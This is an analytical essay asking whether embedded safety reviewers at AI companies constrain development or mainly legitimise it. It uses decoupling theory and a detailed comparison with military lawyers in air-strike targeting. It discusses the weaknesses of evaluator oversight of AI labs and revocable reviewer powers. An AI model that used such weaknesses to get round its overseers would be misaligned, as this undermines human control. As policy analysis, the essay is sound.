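# Do safety reviewers inside AI labs constrain development or mainly legitimise it?

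## What would it mean for a reviewer to constrain an organisation, or to legitimise it?

AI companies employ people to judge whether a model is safe enough to train, use inside the company or release. These people are embedded reviewers: they work inside an organisation and judge whether its planned actions meet a legal or safety standard, as a bank's compliance officer or an army's lawyer does. Defenders of reviewers at AI labs think they change decisions that nobody else can change, while critics think they mostly make risky work look acceptable.

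In autumn 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. It cited as precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The newsletter writer SE Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei had given as an example, is not a meaningful check because it has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take back. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing such evaluators into law.

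Military lawyers who advise commanders on air strikes are a useful comparison because they too are experts who judge their own organisation's plans. They apply an open-ended standard, sometimes within minutes, and someone else decides whether to strike.

The most important standard here is proportionality, the rule of war that forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Craig Jones, a geographer who studies American and Israeli targeting, writes in *Law and Urban Warfare* that the lawyers' advice "both constrains and enables military action". This is plausible, but hard to apply without first defining what would count as constraining and what would count as enabling.

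### Constraint and legitimation

A reviewer constrains an organisation when the organisation acts differently than it would have without the reviewer. A reviewer legitimises an action when their involvement makes it look more acceptable to insiders or outsiders. Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the reviewer, which nobody can observe, so records of objections and delays are less useful as evidence than they seem. A company might delay a release by a month after its safety team objects, but the team constrained nothing if the engineers had already found the same fault and planned the same month of repairs. A team with no recorded objections may still have constrained a great deal, because engineers drop plans that they expect the team to reject.

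Legitimation also needs an audience, such as an engineer with private doubts who carries on because the safety team cleared the work, or a legislator who lets a bill drop merely because the company has a safety team. Review can instead make an action look worse than if nobody had reviewed it, as when a reviewer resigns in public.

Constraint and legitimation are separate effects, so a reviewer can produce either, both or neither, as four hypothetical cases show. A safety researcher who persuades colleagues to remove a dangerous set of documents from a model's training data constrains the company without legitimising it if nobody else hears of it. A committee that approves every launch put before it legitimises the company without constraining it if lobbyists cite those approvals to legislators. A military lawyer who talks a commander into using a smaller bomb does both if the press office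 then tells reporters that lawyers cleared the strike. A reviewer does neither if their memo arrives after the release, changes nothing and reassures no one.

Most of the disagreement comes from the case where a reviewer both constrains and legitimises, because a reviewer can improve every decision and still leave the world worse off. In an example with invented numbers, an organisation wants to take many risky actions, and resistance from the public, legislators or its own staff stops some of them. Without review, 50 actions get through and each does 10 units of harm, for a total of 500. With review, each action does only 7 units of harm, but the reviewer's presence weakens the resistance, so 80 actions get through and the total rises to 560.

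It helps to split the change in two. Had the number of actions stayed at 50, review would have brought the harm down to 350, a saving of 150. The 30 extra actions then add 210. The break-even point lies at about 71 actions, since 500 divided by 7 is 71.4. More generally, write $n_0$ and $h_0$ for the number of actions and the harm per action without review, and $n_1$ and $h_1$ for the same quantities with it. Review lowers total harm only if

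$$\frac{n_1}{n_0} < \frac{h_0}{h_1}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 10/7, so review has a net benefit as long as the number of actions grows by less than about 43 per cent.

Some growth in acceptance is therefore harmless, and even deserved, because the actions are safer and outsiders have less to object to. The problem arises when acceptance grows faster than safety. The arithmetic ignores any benefits of the actions and assumes that the 30 extra ones are no worse than the rest, though outside resistance might well have been stopping the worst. Still, it shows where the two sides disagree. A defender of embedded review can accept the example's structure but deny that anyone relaxes enough to raise the number of actions from 50 to 80. A critic can go further than the example and deny that harm per action falls to 7, or falls at all.

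### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Organisational sociology gives that critic some support. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often set up offices, programmes and professional posts because society expects them to. The organisation gains legitimacy and resources from these structures whether or not they work. But they tend to interfere with daily operations, so an organisation loses efficiency if it enforces them strictly and legitimacy if it drops them. Organisations commonly respond with what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, in which the formal structure stays in place and the work goes on apart from it. Goals become vague (hospitals "treat, not cure, patients"), performance data disappear, and inspection becomes ceremonial.

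Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupling should be most common where outsiders find the product hard to appraise. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate, and judging an AI model's safety seems more like judging a graduate than a car. Decoupling also doesn't require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan describe staff who believe in the structure and work hard behind the scenes to make things work. A safety team could be sincere, busy and decoupled, so its members' dedication is weak evidence that it constrains development. Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical, however, and they support it with illustrations rather than measurements.

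Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, extended the idea to the courts that judge organisations. American civil rights law left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges gradually came to treat having them as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. Through this symbolic compliance, the organisations that the law is supposed to regulate end up defining, in practice, what counts as obeying it.

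Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of structures. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to test how this deference related to outcomes. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure when the judge treated it as evidence for the employer without examining whether it worked, or despite clear signs that it did not. Each structure a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of even a partial employee victory. The odds were about 70 per cent lower when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, so an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much.

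One of their examples is the harassment case *Leopold v. Baccarat*. Under the employer's complaint procedure, the employee was supposed to report first to the immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged this and still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges may have reached their verdicts on other grounds and mentioned the policy afterwards, and Krieger and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out from written opinions. But they observe that the association is strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise lean towards employees. It also persists in rulings on employers' requests to end a case without trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. These findings make a purely strategic explanation less likely, but they don't prove that deference caused the losses.

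Some of these structures do have an effect. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agreements with concrete hiring goals, for which employers had to answer to the government, raised the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. Why some structures work and others don't is far from settled; *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's book on the subject, lists it among the open questions.

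Researchers have applied both ideas to AI companies, but the evidence so far is thinner. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that regulatory pressure multiplies visible governance structures without a matching gain in operational control, but leaves this for others to test. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies decoupling to companies' AI ethics staff, but adds that insiders often have discretion over how to interpret a company's policy and can use it to bring daily work closer to what the company professes.

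The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on fairness, transparency, safety and related matters in AI. The work has become more professional over the years, with dedicated posts and routine procedures. Yet practitioners say that understaffing and product groups' deadlines leave time only for surface-level evaluation, and many fear that their work is becoming a "check-the-box" exercise. This looks much like decoupling. But 106 of the studies rest on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review mostly records how practitioners experience their work. Establishing that they constrain development would require knowing what the products would have been like without them, which the review cannot show.

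### Four powers

How much a reviewer can constrain an organisation depends heavily on what happens after the reviewer says no. Reviewers can have four kinds of power, ordered here roughly from weaker to stronger.

The weakest power is the right to be consulted. The decision-maker must ask for the reviewer's opinion but may ignore it. Military lawyers advising on a strike are normally in this position, since the commander decides. Consultation can change a great deal if the decision-maker respects the adviser, but it works only by persuasion. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns that if evaluators' findings carry little weight in decisions, the arrangement "may not amount to much".

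A reviewer with the power to delay can hold up work until the review is finished. The delay can make a lab miss its launch date, or an air force lose a target that is about to drive away. This gives the reviewer leverage, because fixing the fault may be quicker than arguing about it. Managers resent this power because of the delays it can cause. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often meet resistance from leadership when their work would postpone a launch.

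A reviewer with the power to escalate or publish can take a disagreement past the person in charge, to a superior or to the outside world. Armed forces sometimes make escalation automatic. *Law and Urban Warfare* describes the American "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths at which a commander needs approval from higher up. The strength of this safeguard depended on who chose the number. It was 30 for the bombing of Baghdad in 2003, and a strike that reached it went to the defence secretary or the president. In the war against the Islamic State, it was reportedly zero in mid-2015 and 50 a year later, when American forces considered bombing a bank full of cash.

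When three METR researchers reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, the company held the right to block or redact the result, so they could publish only with its permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its later risk assessments, for which METR staff have access close to an employee's.

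A reviewer has a veto if they can stop an action and the person in charge cannot override them alone. A veto may settle a single decision, but SE Gyges's objection to METR's role applies to all of these powers, including vetoes. If the company can withdraw a power or replace the person who holds it, the reviewer keeps it only as long as the company tolerates it.

A reviewer's formal power probably also helps to legitimise the organisation. Approval reassures people more when it comes from someone who could have stopped the project than from someone who could only comment, so a company has reason to advertise a reviewer's veto even if it expects the reviewer never to use it.

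### Where the comparison with war is weak

A military lawyer applies law that exists outside the armed forces, in treaties and custom, and no commander can amend it before a strike. Reviewers at an AI lab have no comparable body of settled law, though some statutes exist. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. But whether a particular model is safe enough is still largely decided under the company's own safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. The company can rewrite this framework, as Anthropic did in early 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the revised policy commits the company to delaying development where needed "until and unless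 we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The contrast is one of degree. Jones stresses that the limits set by the law of war can also stretch, and that American lawyers apply American interpretations of it.

The other weakness is that military lawyers belong to a profession and safety reviewers at AI labs do not. Meyer and Rowan describe professions as occupations that society controls through licensing, certifying and schooling, but no outside body admits safety reviewers, sets their duties or can strike them off. SE Gyges draws a similar contrast with accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. A lawyer who refuses to approve a strike can appeal to duties that the commander did not write, whereas a safety researcher who refuses to approve a model can appeal only to personal judgement and the company's own policy.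 So a lab's reviewers can probably constrain less than the military record suggests. They may also legitimise less, because a licensed lawyer's approval has the authority of a profession behind it, and AI safety is not yet a profession.

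## How does a military lawyer take part in choosing a target?

Until the late twentieth century, military lawyers had almost no part in choosing targets. Howard Brundage, an American army lawyer in the Second World War, called himself and his colleagues "a part of the overhead" (Craig Jones, *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, Lieber Institute, 2021). In Vietnam, the American military literally locked its lawyers out of the control rooms where officers decided on air strikes. Many armed forces now consult lawyers before, during and after a strike, but the commander still decides whether to go ahead.

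### From My Lai to the air operations centre

The change began with the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American troops killed more than 300 civilians in Vietnam. An Army investigation found that poor training in the law of war was one of many causes, and the Department of Defense later set up a Law of War Program. The programme gave lawyers a role in teaching the law and drafting rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how troops may use force. Lawyers could now influence pilots' instructions, but they did not yet review air targets systematically.

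Between 1971 and 1973, Canadian experts proposed a rule on legal advisers that had no counterpart in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, according to *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978). In 1977 it became Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements those conventions. The article requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level" but defines neither phrase, so a state can comply by posting lawyers to every brigade or only to its highest headquarters. The article also does not oblige commanders to follow the advice.

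In *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, the International Committee of the Red Cross says it regards the duty as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the protocol. The United States has not joined and objects to other parts of the protocol, but it accepts Article 82.

American lawyers advised on air targets in Panama in 1989, and did so systematically for the first time in the Gulf War of 1991, when they vetted planned targets in Iraq from a headquarters in Florida and bunkers in Riyadh. After 2001 the work became routine. At the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, American lawyers and colleagues from other NATO states reviewed targets around the clock, and the base moved the American lawyers' sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor. Israel's military also began to involve lawyers more at about the same time. A former Israeli military lawyer told Jones that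 a lawyer in an operational planning meeting was "unheard of" in the 1990s, but that the military now "cannot move without them".

Much of this history comes from Jones's research for the book *The War Lawyers*. Over several years he interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other people with targeting experience in the American and Israeli militaries, and he also did historical research. According to the podcast Law and the Future of War, he conducted over 50 interviews with military lawyers, which suggests that lawyers supplied most of the testimony. The interviews are good evidence of how the work is organised and how lawyers understand it, but weaker evidence of how often legal advice changed a strike, because people may best remember the times they made a difference.

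### A planned strike, step by step

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. A slide presentation by Van Hoofstat (2017) includes an example of a target card for a military headquarters. The stated purpose of the attack is to weaken an armed force that threatens civilians in Tripoli. Under American doctrine, such a target would go through the six phases.

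The commander sets the objectives, and a subordinate command nominates the headquarters as a target because striking it would help achieve one of them. The nomination goes to a targeting cell, where planners, intelligence staff, weapons specialists and lawyers prepare strikes for the commander's approval.

**Identification.** Analysts then have to show that the nomination identifies the building correctly. Van Hoofstat's card cites human sources and intercepted signals. In the American system, agencies such as the CIA also vet the target, but only once its electronic folder contains some information on collateral damage, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. Staff also check the target against a list of protected places.

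The lawyer's later advice depends on this step, because even a careful weighing of the expected harm to civilians is of little use if the analysts have the wrong building. In 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed what the American military had identified as a car-bomb factory in Mosul. It was two family homes, and the strike killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Jones (2021), in *The lawyers who sign off who lives and dies in modern wars*, describes meeting Razzo more than three years later, when Razzo was still in chronic pain.

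**Collateral damage estimate.** Analysts next estimate the harm to people and property nearby. Van Hoofstat's slides show five levels of analysis. The first four use circles around the target, which shrink from 500 metres to 20, and the fifth estimates casualties. In the slides, the analysis stops at level two for a barracks but goes to level five for the headquarters. The headquarters entry reads "D:250, N:12", which apparently means 250 expected casualties by day and 12 by night.

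Specialists match the target to a weapon, using models that account for the building's size and hardness, the aircraft's altitude and the angle at which the bomb falls. The card specifies an Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb, and permits an attack only at night. By the card's figures, attacking only at night cuts expected casualties by about 95 per cent. Lawyers often suggest such changes. Jones's examples are a different weapon, a different time, or a delay while analysts gather more intelligence. But a planner or weapons specialist could also have suggested the night attack, so the card alone is no evidence that a lawyer constrained anything.

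The lawyer reviews the intelligence and the plan, several times if the target is difficult. Jones's *In good faith* lists the main questions: whether the commander can positively identify the target as military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what else could reduce that harm. A lawyer who is satisfied may answer "No legal objection", which means that the lawyer knows of no rule against the strike but leaves open whether it is wise.

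The commander approves, rejects or modifies the list of targets. Crews then plan the mission, and staff check again that the target is valid. If it becomes clear that the headquarters is no longer a lawful target, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

### A strike decided in minutes

A vehicle carrying an enemy commander may be in view for only a few minutes. American doctrine calls a strike on an unplanned target like this dynamic targeting, and its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The legal questions are the same as for a planned strike, but staff work on several steps at once and the lawyer has far less information. Lawyers told Jones they were "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning confident in the intelligence, but often acknowledged serious gaps in it for dynamic ones.

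One American special operations headquarters in Baghdad cleared many thousands of strikes during the war against the Islamic State. Each person whose approval the commander needed, including lawyers, held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. When all the paddles showed green, the commander authorised the strike. "Sometimes it took seconds," an official who worked there told Jones. The room's procedure gave the lawyer something close to a veto, but almost no time to think. Elsewhere, the lawyer might be asleep, at the gym or across the base when the decision was made.

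Planned strikes are better documented than dynamic ones but less common. According to Jones's Lieber Institute article, about 85 per cent of targets in the American-led campaign against the Islamic State from 2014 were dynamic. Jones also cites a Human Rights Watch investigation that found time-sensitive strikes tend to cause more civilian casualties than planned ones. The shortened legal review may be part of the reason, but troops under fire also call in many of these strikes, and the intelligence is thinner.

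Lawyers still have some influence over urgent strikes, because much of it comes earlier. Under American doctrine, staff should coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance, including the criteria for urgent targets and the level of risk the commander will accept. A lawyer who helped write the rules of engagement has already affected the strike on the vehicle, even if nobody asks for legal advice at the time.

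### The three rules

Distinction is the rule that an attack may be aimed only at combatants and military objectives. Schmitt and Widmar (2014), in *On Target*, note that the United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I but accept nearly all of its targeting rules as customary law. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A school can therefore become a lawful target when enemy troops occupy it, and may stop being one when they leave. The United States reads the definition broadly, to include objects that help an enemy sustain a war as well as fight it. On that reading, a bank full of the Islamic State's cash can qualify.

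The rule of precautions requires an attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a suitable weapon and giving a warning unless the attack depends on surprise. NATO allies disagree about how far the rule goes. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) included the principle that an attacker choosing between targets of similar advantage should pick the one with the least risk of collateral damage, but the United States entered a reservation against the wording.

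Proportionality applies once the target is lawful and some civilian harm still seems likely. The attacker must forecast that harm and weigh it against the expected military advantage, which must be "concrete and direct". Gillard (2018) argues that the harm should include foreseeable disease and, in principle, mental injury, although this is hard to measure.

This comparison cannot produce a single correct number because both sides of it are forecasts, civilian lives and military gains have no common unit, and the law sets no ratio at which harm becomes excessive. A commander could reasonably approve the night attack on the headquarters, with 12 expected casualties, if he thinks its loss will halt attacks on the city for a month, or refuse it if he thinks the enemy staff will move to another building within two days. It is much harder to imagine a reasonable commander approving the daytime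 attack, with 250 expected casualties, under either forecast.

So the rule excludes some answers and leaves a range of defensible ones. A lawyer can object firmly to a strike that falls clearly outside that range, but within it can do little more than try to persuade the commander. The lawyer also depends on the commander for half of the comparison, because, as the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* points out, the attacker has to assess the value of the military advantage. A lawyer who argues that 12 casualties are too many may therefore have to tell the commander that the operation matters less than the commander believes.

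### What a casualty threshold decides

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value determines who must approve a strike. It does not make proportionality exact, and the law still determines whether anyone may approve the strike.

Suppose the casualties on the headquarters card are all civilian deaths. Under the Baghdad cut-off of 30, the commander in the field could approve the night attack but would have to refer the daytime one to superiors. Under a cut-off of zero, the commander would have to refer both. The choice of cut-off would not affect whether the night attack was lawful. Killing five civilians to destroy one parked truck could be unlawful even though five is below 30, and a strike expected to kill 40 could be lawful if the expected military advantage were great enough.

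A low cut-off can still constrain strikes, because referral takes time and shows the plan to people who did not draw it up. But staff may come to treat the number as an allowance and stop asking whether a strike below it is justified. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, presents the cut-off value as one example of a wider habit of turning legal judgement into arithmetic. Dorsey expects AI systems that help select targets to strengthen this habit, because they produce many numerical estimates quickly.

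The Pentagon removed the cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, and officials later discussed whether to bring them back. The 2018 doctrine still requires a target to be referred to the defence secretary or the president if its expected collateral damage exceeds the regional command's criteria. It also forbids using a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone to decide whether to strike or refer a target.

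### Advice, responsibility and reporting lines

A military lawyer formally has only the right to be consulted, and even that depends on the commander's habits. Some commanders keep a lawyer beside them day and night, while others prefer to reach one by pager. In the 1991 Gulf War, an air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell over what Jones calls a "clash of personalities". Lawyers told Jones that commanders who dislike their advice often tell them to "stay in their lane".

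The lawyer's position is stronger than it sounds because the commander may face prosecution. Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, writes that a court would treat a commander's refusal to follow legal advice as a reason for harsher punishment. A commander who relied in good faith on mistaken advice should escape conviction, in Dinstein's view, unless the advice was manifestly wrong. The lawyer who gave it could face charges as an accomplice. Commanders therefore have a personal reason to seek and follow legal advice, and many ask the lawyer "can we go ahead?", as though asking permission.

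Dinstein says that Israeli military lawyers can in practice veto a commander's decision, a power he considers unique. Israel's Winograd Commission, which investigated the 2006 war with Hezbollah, objected to the time spent consulting lawyers and concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting. Dinstein replies that the lawyers sit only at the headquarters of large formations, where staff discussions take place anyway.

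NATO has a common targeting doctrine but no common authority on the law. In a later edition of the doctrine, the United States reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations, partly because it defines a target more narrowly than NATO does. Lawyers from different countries may therefore give different advice on the same building. The ICRC urges them to cooperate so that their opinions agree on most points.

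Armed forces also differ in who the lawyer answers to, and the ICRC describes two arrangements. In some forces, the lawyer answers only to the unit's commander. In others, the commander directs the lawyer from day to day, while the defence ministry's legal department has overall direction. Under the second arrangement, the lawyer can take a disagreement with the commander to the legal department.

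American military lawyers can raise a legal concern with lawyers above their own commander's level. In *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, Maurer (2025), a retired army lawyer, explains that they owe their professional duties to the Department of Defense, not to the commander they advise. He gives the example of a division commander who doubts the legality of an order from above. The division's lawyer can contact the lawyer at corps headquarters, who can contact the next lawyer up, as far as the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the department's general counsel. If the lawyers agree that the order is unlawful, the one serving the officer who issued it can advise that officer to withdraw or change it.

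Every lawyer along this route still only advises, and the route is far too slow for a strike decided in seconds. It also depends on having lawyers at tactical headquarters. Maurer notes that no American law requires them there, so a defence secretary could remove them by directive.

A commander who writes a lawyer's performance report can use it to punish unwelcome advice without overruling that advice. The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), an order that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in March, requires lawyers' rating chains, the superiors who assess them, to reflect that the services' senior lawyers control all their legal work. It also tells the services to preserve the senior military lawyers' statutory independence. In principle, this should make a lawyer less dependent on the commander.

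It also makes the independence of the most senior lawyers more important. Soon after taking office in 2025, Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, whom he called "roadblocks" (Defense One, 2026). Current and former military lawyers in Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) questioned the motives for the March overhaul, and some feared it would gut legal oversight.

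In July 2026, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, who co-wrote *On Target* and was by then legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced plans to retire. Widmar cited personal reasons for leaving nearly a year before the end of the term, according to *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026). The departure is therefore weak evidence of pressure on legal advice, but the post is one of the last places an American military lawyer can take a disagreement.

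## Have military lawyers changed which targets are struck?

Military lawyers have very probably changed how commanders carry out some strikes, usually by suggesting a different weapon or hour, or a delay. There is much less evidence that they have stopped strikes a commander badly wanted. The best research consists of interviews with the people involved and a comparison of American bombing campaigns before and after lawyers joined the planning. Neither can show how a particular strike would have differed without a lawyer. In several known cases, lawyers objected outright and lost, at least at first.

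### What twenty army lawyers described

Scholars argued for decades about whether states obey international law, with little evidence of how officials behave from day to day. The international lawyer Benedict Kingsbury wrote in 1998 that the available impressions might rise to the level of "anecdata". Dickinson (2010), in *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, sought better evidence by interviewing twenty judge advocates, who are lawyers in the American armed forces. Most had served in Iraq or Afghanistan in the previous five years, and a few in the Gulf War of 1991 or the Balkans. Many of the interviews took place in April 2007 at the Army's school for judge advocates in Virginia, where officers with about eight years in the corps had come for a second round of training.

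Dickinson concluded that lawyers embedded with troops can help produce battlefield decisions that comply with international law. In Dickinson's account, this seems most likely when the lawyers understand the rules and believe in them, answer to their own hierarchy, can bring about rewards for compliance or penalties for violations, and work alongside the people whose conduct they review.

Dickinson adapted these conditions mainly from research on civilian bureaucracies, including Serge Taylor's study of the environmental impact statements that American agencies write before projects such as dams. Dickinson also cites Meyer and Rowan, whose theory predicts that many compliance offices will be ceremonial. The conditions are in effect a proposal about when such an office will be more than ceremonial.

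Placing lawyers close to operations can make it harder for them to stay independent. A lawyer who sits in the planning meeting hears about a strike while the planners can still change it easily, which is a good reason to have lawyers there. But a lawyer who lives and works with a unit will also want its approval. Advisers told Jones how important it was to "fit in" with commanders and staff. Some had widened their role by introducing themselves to specialists, requesting more intelligence or asking to join meetings they hadn't been invited to. A lawyer who gains access by being agreeable risks losing it by objecting, and a separate hierarchy is meant to make that loss bearable.

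The threat of punishment falls mostly on a commander's subordinates. American military law makes it an offence to disobey an order or regulation, and a commander can punish minor offences without a trial. A lawyer can urge the commander to punish a soldier this way, but only someone higher up can punish the commander. The threat may have been weak even for ordinary troops. Dickinson cites an August 2007 New York Times report headlined "Marines' Trials in Iraq Killings Are Withering".

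The study is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but much weaker evidence of how often it works. All twenty interviewees were lawyers describing the value of their own profession. Dickinson reached most of them through the Army's school, with its permission, and found several others through earlier interviewees. Recruiting through the school would have missed officers who had resigned in frustration after three years. The interviews also provide no comparison between units with lawyers and similar units without them.

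### Suggestions that leave no record

Jones's larger set of interviews supports the same conclusion. One lawyer had given legal input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone. Another said legal advice seemed to have an "almost divine power" that could make commanders hesitate or depart from their intuition. A lawyer in Jones's account of the same research described being "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death".

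Lawyers exert much of this influence by suggesting how to strike. One told Jones that advice should "maximise the space for the commander to make a decision".

Advice in this form is very hard to trace afterwards. Suppose a planner proposes dropping a 2,000-pound bomb on a warehouse at noon. The lawyer asks whether a 500-pound bomb at three in the morning would do, and the commander agrees. The aircrew receives the revised order and doesn't need to know who suggested the changes. An investigator would find no objection on file because nobody refused anything. The people who would have been near the warehouse at noon never learn that they were in danger. The next time, the planner may propose the smaller bomb and the night attack from the start, in which case even the lawyer would have no specific change to cite.

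Without a record, it is also easy to credit lawyers with changes that weapons specialists would have made anyway. *Off Target* (2003), Human Rights Watch's investigation of the invasion of Iraq, describes a computer model that American air forces used to find the weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day that would combine the greatest effect with the fewest civilian casualties. An outsider trying to separate the lawyers' influence from the specialists' would need drafts of the same plans from before and after a lawyer read them, ideally for hundreds of strikes. Armed forces keep those drafts secret.

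### How law changed American bombing

In *Legitimate Targets?* (2014), Janina Dill, a political scientist at Oxford, looked for the influence of law in the choice of targets. She compared American air wars from 1965 to 2003 and interviewed dozens of military professionals. The role of law varied greatly between campaigns. The United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1972 largely without considering the law of war. Legal considerations played some part in the bombing of Iraq in 1991, and Colonel Raymond Rupert, the commanding general's legal adviser, called that war "the most legalistic war" ever fought. By 2003, law was arguably built more thoroughly into the air campaign than into any other part of the invasion of Iraq.

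Dill distinguishes two things that people often conflate when they call law effective. Law has "behavioural relevance" if consulting it leads a state to act differently than it would have based on its interests and other moral beliefs alone. It has "normative success" if the resulting conduct is acceptable to whichever audience is judging. Like constraint, behavioural relevance depends on what the state would otherwise have done, but it is broader, because consulting the law could also lead a state to bomb things it would otherwise have left alone.

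Dill found that law did affect what the United States bombed, and that much of the effect went in this unexpected direction. The explanation lies in the requirement that a military objective contribute effectively to military action. The treaty does not specify how direct the contribution has to be. Dill sets out this problem in a 2015 article, *The 21st-Century Belligerent's Trilemma*, which the American Branch of the International Law Association reprinted in *A Report Card on the Laws of Armed Conflict* (2026).

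Dill measures directness in causal steps. Destroying a power plant that supplies an army weakens the army in one step, because it immediately has less power to fight with. Destroying the company that supplies its food takes two steps, because the soldiers first go hungry and then fight less well. Attacks on ordinary taxable industry also take two, because the state first loses revenue and then buys fewer weapons. The Islamic State's bank full of cash would presumably belong here too. Attacks on propaganda broadcasters or symbolic buildings take three or more, because civilians have to become disaffected, then withdraw their support from their leaders or pass their worries on to relatives at the front, and only then might the army weaken.

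Dill reads the First Additional Protocol as allowing attacks only on targets one step removed from the fighting. Dill argues that the Protocol applies in the same way to every party, whatever it is fighting for. If progress towards a state's political aims counted as military advantage, a state that wanted to change its enemy's government could lawfully bomb more kinds of building than a state that wanted to recover a border province. "Military advantage" must therefore mean an advantage in defeating the opposing forces, and political aims must be pursued afterwards. Dill calls this the logic of sufficiency, because it permits only the violence that two militaries need in order to fight each other. Under the rival logic of efficiency, a state attacks whatever targets will bring about the political result it wants soonest.

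Both logics can be defended on humanitarian grounds. A contained war spares most of society, and a short, intense war may kill fewer people because it ends sooner.

American practice moved towards efficiency in the same decades that lawyers began to take part in planning strikes. A 2007 targeting handbook from Joint Forces Command, then a joint headquarters of the American military, endorsed attacks on targets "whether military, political, economic, or other". In the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO attacked civilian industry and infrastructure to put pressure on Slobodan Milošević and his associates. Human Rights Watch lists a tobacco factory and a ski resort among the targets. NATO also bombed Serbia's state broadcaster, and a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal thought that stopping propaganda was a "more debatable" legal basis for such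 an attack.

In Iraq in 2003, 1,799 aim points, about 9 per cent of the total, were part of a mission to suppress the regime's ability to command its forces and "govern the State", the second-largest category in the campaign. Dill treats these strikes as chosen with regime change in mind, but the figure is better read as an upper limit on such strikes. Commanding an army is a military matter on any reading of the law, and some of the aim points must have been ordinary command posts.

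Dill thinks the two trends are connected rather than coincidental, and explained why in an interview with Brett Rosenberg. Law, Dill said, gives officials a ready-made compromise between what is useful and what is right, and specifies what they have to do. It also makes violations easier to see, so officials feel that obeying it is in their own interest. Both effects guide behaviour well when a rule is precise, but when it is vague, officials under pressure to end a war quickly can choose the interpretation that suits them and still consider themselves law-abiding, and others may agree. A planner who wants to bomb a television station might hesitate if guided only by conscience, but can go ahead with fewer doubts if the station arguably meets the legal test for a target.

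It probably matters who interprets the rule. Dill notes that in many countries one institution writes military doctrine and another interprets the law of war, whereas in the United States the Department of Defense does both. In 2007 the Army distanced itself from the doctrine that had encouraged efficiency targeting, and Joint Forces Command followed in 2008, though the Air Force kept it. The critics' main complaint was that the doctrine assumed commanders could predict the effects of an attack far better than they can, and law was not the reason for the change.

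Comparing a few air wars cannot isolate the effect of law. Between Vietnam and 2003, guided bombs became common, the Soviet Union collapsed and America's war aims changed, and any of these could have altered the list of targets. Dill's interviews with Air Force commanders and operators help because they show people using legal categories as they made decisions, but the interviewees may also have described those decisions in terms they learned in training. Whether the shift counts as a failure of constraint also depends on a contested reading of the treaty. A lawyer who accepts the American view that war-sustaining objects are legitimate targets would say the planners simply made full use of what the law allows.

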